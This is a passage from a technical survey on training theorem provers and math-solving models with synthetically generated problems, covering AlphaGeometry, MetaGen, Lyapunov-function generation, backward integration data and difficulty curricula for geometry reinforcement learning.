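The model therefore learned useful constructions without seeing a human proof. It also benefited from the 91 million proofs without constructions. None of the 30 test problems appeared in the generated data.

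Later work shows that a fast enough engine can find many of these constructions by blind search, although they had seemed to need learning. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, solved 25 of the same problems by adding points at random, with no neural network. They solved 28 by preferring points with special properties, such as a midpoint that happens to lie on an existing circle. They report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. Their engine is about twenty times faster than AlphaGeometry's and has stronger rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how the points were chosen. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved only four fewer problems than AlphaGeometry using purely symbolic methods, including an old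 one that turns geometry into polynomial equations.

### Theorems that come with proofs

The same idea works in general-purpose formal languages. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (Wang and Deng, 2020) uses Metamath, a language whose only rule of inference is to substitute expressions for the variables in a known theorem. The paper's generator, MetaGen, makes such substitutions and joins the resulting proofs. For instance, one proof might show that $x=1$ follows from $x^2=1$ and $x>0$, and another that $x>0$ follows from $x^3>0$. Joining them proves that $x=1$ follows from $x^2=1$ and $x^3>0$.

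Wang and Deng point out that generating theorems is much easier than proving them, because a generator can produce any new theorem, while a prover has to reach a particular one. Conjecturers like the one in STP can also choose what to state, but they write statements without proofs, so some are unprovable.

Adding 10 million theorems generated by MetaGen to a training set of about 22,000 human proofs raised the number of test theorems proved from 557 to 600, out of 2,720. Without any human proofs, a prover trained on 300,000 generated theorems proved 357. An untrained version proved 219, but a simple method based on text similarity proved 312, so 45 theorems is a fairer estimate of the gain. MetaGen still needed theorem statements written by people as raw material.

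In *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data*, Firoiu, Aygün and colleagues (2021) trained a prover using only axioms. Their generator draws a chain of random consequences from the axioms, favouring short ones, and takes the last as the theorem. The prover doesn't see the generator's proof. It searches for its own and learns from its successes, as in expert iteration, so this way of generating problems guarantees only that a proof exists. That guarantee is still valuable, because without it many of STP's attempts were on statements that had no proof.

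In most of the ten subject areas tested, the best prover solved nearly all new problems from the generator. It solved 72% of 606 problems written by people, compared with 42% for the same prover without learning.

### Lyapunov functions

Choosing the answer first can also produce training data for problems that nobody knows how to solve in general. Consider a system whose state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x=f(x)$ and which can rest at $x=0$. It is stable if a state that starts near 0 stays near 0. The mathematician Lyapunov proved in 1892 that this holds if there is a function $V$ that is zero at the origin, positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and satisfies

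$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0 .$$

A Lyapunov function $V$ behaves like energy that a system can never gain. No general method for finding one is known, so Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, start from $V$ and build a system that has it as a Lyapunov function.

For example, let $V=x^2+2y^2$, with gradient $(2x,4y)$. The motion $(-x,-y)$ lowers $V$. We can then add any motion at right angles to the gradient, because it leaves $V$ unchanged. Adding $3x\cdot(-2y,\,x)$ gives the system

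$$\dot x=-x-6xy,\qquad \dot y=-y+3x^2 .$$

The added terms cancel in the product, leaving $-2x^2-4y^2$, so $V$ is a Lyapunov function for this system. The solver is given only the two equations and must find $V$.

Alfarano and colleagues trained small networks on a million polynomial systems built this way, a million non-polynomial ones, or both. They then added 300 problems solved by existing software to the training data and tested the models on random systems with no known answer. With 50 guesses per system, the models found Lyapunov functions for 10.1% of polynomial systems with up to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best earlier tool. They also solved 12.7% of non-polynomial systems, a class for which no algorithm was known, though the check for these covers a region around the origin rather than all of space. Many random systems are unstable and have no Lyapunov function,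 so even a perfect solver would score well below 100%.

The non-polynomial result is the best evidence in this area that backward generation can lead to answers new to people as well as to the model. Backward generation added less for polynomial systems. A model trained only on problems that existing software had solved found solutions for 11.7% of systems with two or three equations, while the model trained mostly on backward problems found them for 11.8%. For systems with up to five equations, the model trained on software-solved problems found solutions for 8.0%.

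### Problems that people would not ask

A backward generator chooses solutions at random, which produces an unusual mixture of problems. Lample and Charton compared backward generation with forward generation, which writes a random function and keeps it if SymPy, a free algebra program, can integrate it. The table shows the share of test problems that each model solved within 50 answers.

| Training data | Backward problems | Forward problems |
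|---|---|---|
| Forward | 17.2% | 96.2% |
| Backward | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| Backward and integration by parts | 99.7% | 56.1% |
| All three | 99.7% | 94.3% |

The model trained on 40 million backward problems fails at simple-looking integrals such as $x^5\sin x$. To see why, take the easier $x^3\cos x$, whose integral is

$$x^3\sin x+3x^2\cos x-6x\sin x-6\cos x .$$

To produce the problem of integrating $x^3\cos x$, a backward generator would have to write exactly $x^3\sin x+3x^2\cos x-6x\sin x-6\cos x$ by chance. If it ended with $-5\cos x$ instead, the derivative would be $x^3\cos x-\sin x$, which is a different problem. Simple problems with long answers arise only when many terms cancel during differentiation, and this rarely happens with random functions. Backward problems average 70 tokens and their answers 21, while forward problems average 19 tokens and their answers 50. A model trained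 on backward problems therefore learns that integrating makes expressions shorter.

The integration-by-parts generator corrects some of this without integration software. If $F$ and $G$ have derivatives $f$ and $g$, and the integral of $fG$ is already in the collection, the integral of $Fg$ is $FG-\int fG$. For example, setting $F=x$ and $G=-\cos x$ gives the integral of $x\sin x$ from that of $\cos x$. Even so, the model failed on nearly half of the forward problems until its training data included some problems of that kind.

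Alfarano and colleagues saw better transfer from the start. Their polynomial model solved 73% of random systems for which existing software had found a Lyapunov function. On an easier version of the task, where $V$ may also be zero away from the origin, it solved only 35%. Adding 300 solved examples of this version to the million generated backwards raised that to 89%. The model had apparently learned most of the necessary mathematics and needed only a few examples to adapt. Adding 1,000 of a model's own verified solutions for random systems to its training data raised its success rate on new systems with up to five equations from 9.6% to 11.9%. Backward generation can therefore get a model to its first successes, and expert iteration can then move it towards the problems people care about.

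A high score on a generator's own problems can also mislead when the test problems closely resemble the training problems. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) criticises Lample and Charton's methods for making the two sets far too similar, so some of the 99.7% score may come from near-copies of training expressions.

### Easy problems in disguise

A constructed problem can also contain traces of its answer. Alfarano and colleagues give the example of a polynomial made from the roots 3, 5 and 7. If the program leaves it as $2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7)$, a model can read off the roots, but multiplying out the brackets hides them. The simplest way to build a system with a known Lyapunov function $V$ is to set $f=-\nabla V$, but a model could then recover $V$ just by integrating. Dividing by the length of $\nabla V$ during the construction would also leave a recognisable factor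 in the equations, so the researchers designed the generator to avoid this.

Some of this bias is unavoidable. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) prove in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* that a fast generator of labelled yes-or-no examples for an NP-hard problem can only produce an easier part of that problem, assuming that NP and coNP differ, as most computer scientists believe. SAT, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. When a fast generator labels a formula unsatisfiable, the record of its random choices is a short proof that the label is right. If the generator could produce every unsatisfiable formula, they would all have short proofs, which is impossible if NP and coNP differ.

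They also trained a network on generated examples of an NP-complete question about database queries. It scored 94.2% on new examples from the same generator, but its accuracy dropped on two other test sets that a theorem prover had labelled.

The theorem is about yes-or-no questions, so it doesn't rule out generators that produce only solvable problems. A program can produce every satisfiable formula by choosing the variables' true and false values first and then adding only clauses that those values satisfy, though perhaps not in useful proportions. *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) addresses those proportions by building formulas whose structure matches the target benchmark, with certified labels that don't require running a solver. This improved the trained networks and sped up data generation by orders of magnitude.

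### Setting the difficulty

When a generator builds a problem from its solution, the solution also gives a rough measure of the problem's difficulty. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to train InternGeometry, a 32-billion-parameter language model that works with a symbolic geometry engine for up to 200 steps per problem. The generator adds auxiliary points to random figures and keeps the goals that the engine can prove. The model then attempts these problems without seeing the proofs, and a version of GRPO trains it on its attempts.

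Difficulty is the number of steps in the engine's proof, and the trainer adjusts it to maximise the average size of the advantage. At a success rate $p$, that average is $2p(1-p)$, which is largest when half of the attempts succeed. The table shows how many of 50 IMO problems each version solved within 256 attempts.

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 22 |
| Then RL on hard problems | 24 |
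| Then RL on easy problems | 29 |
| Then RL on all difficulties in random order | 38 |
| Then RL with rising difficulty | 44 |

Most of the gain came from having the whole range of difficulties, as the experiments with inequalities and multiplication would suggest. The order of the problems led to six more being solved. The generator made only about 6,000 problems for this stage, which came after training on another 7,000 examples based on existing problems. The data set is small partly because the language model, with those examples and its general training, started with far more knowledge than AlphaGeometry's model.

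### What people supply, and where else it could work

These systems learn without human solutions, but they still depend on rules that people supply. Lample and Charton's generator uses the rules of calculus and a list of permitted functions, and the generator for Lyapunov functions depends on a theorem from 1892. AlphaGeometry needed a list of ways to construct points, the deduction rules, and a special language for stating problems. Its model learned when to use these tools but could not add to them, and Trinh and colleagues found that its toolkit was much more basic than the one people use.

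The language also limits which problems a system can attempt. The 30 test problems were ones that AlphaGeometry's language could express, and the system solved only 54% of all 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the language's coverage of these problems from 66% to 88%, and the new system solved 84%. The new system also had a better engine, language model, search and training data, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of the data alone. It still couldn't attempt problems about solid geometry, inequalities or an arbitrary number of points.

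Trinh and colleagues list what another field would need to use this method: a formal version of its objects, a way to sample random premises, an engine that derives consequences, and a procedure for tracing each consequence back. They consider combinatorics difficult because its formalisation is at an early stage. Wang and Deng mention a different obstacle in HOL Light, Coq and Isabelle. Tactics in these formal languages break a goal into smaller goals, so building theorems forwards would require reverse tactics, which the systems did not provide.

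Even where all the parts exist, somebody has to decide which problems are worth generating. Firoiu and colleagues note that problems can be hard and varied without being interesting. Their example is factoring the product of two large primes, a hard problem whose answer is known to the program that multiplied them. They suggest favouring theorems that help prove others, although their own generator doesn't yet do this.
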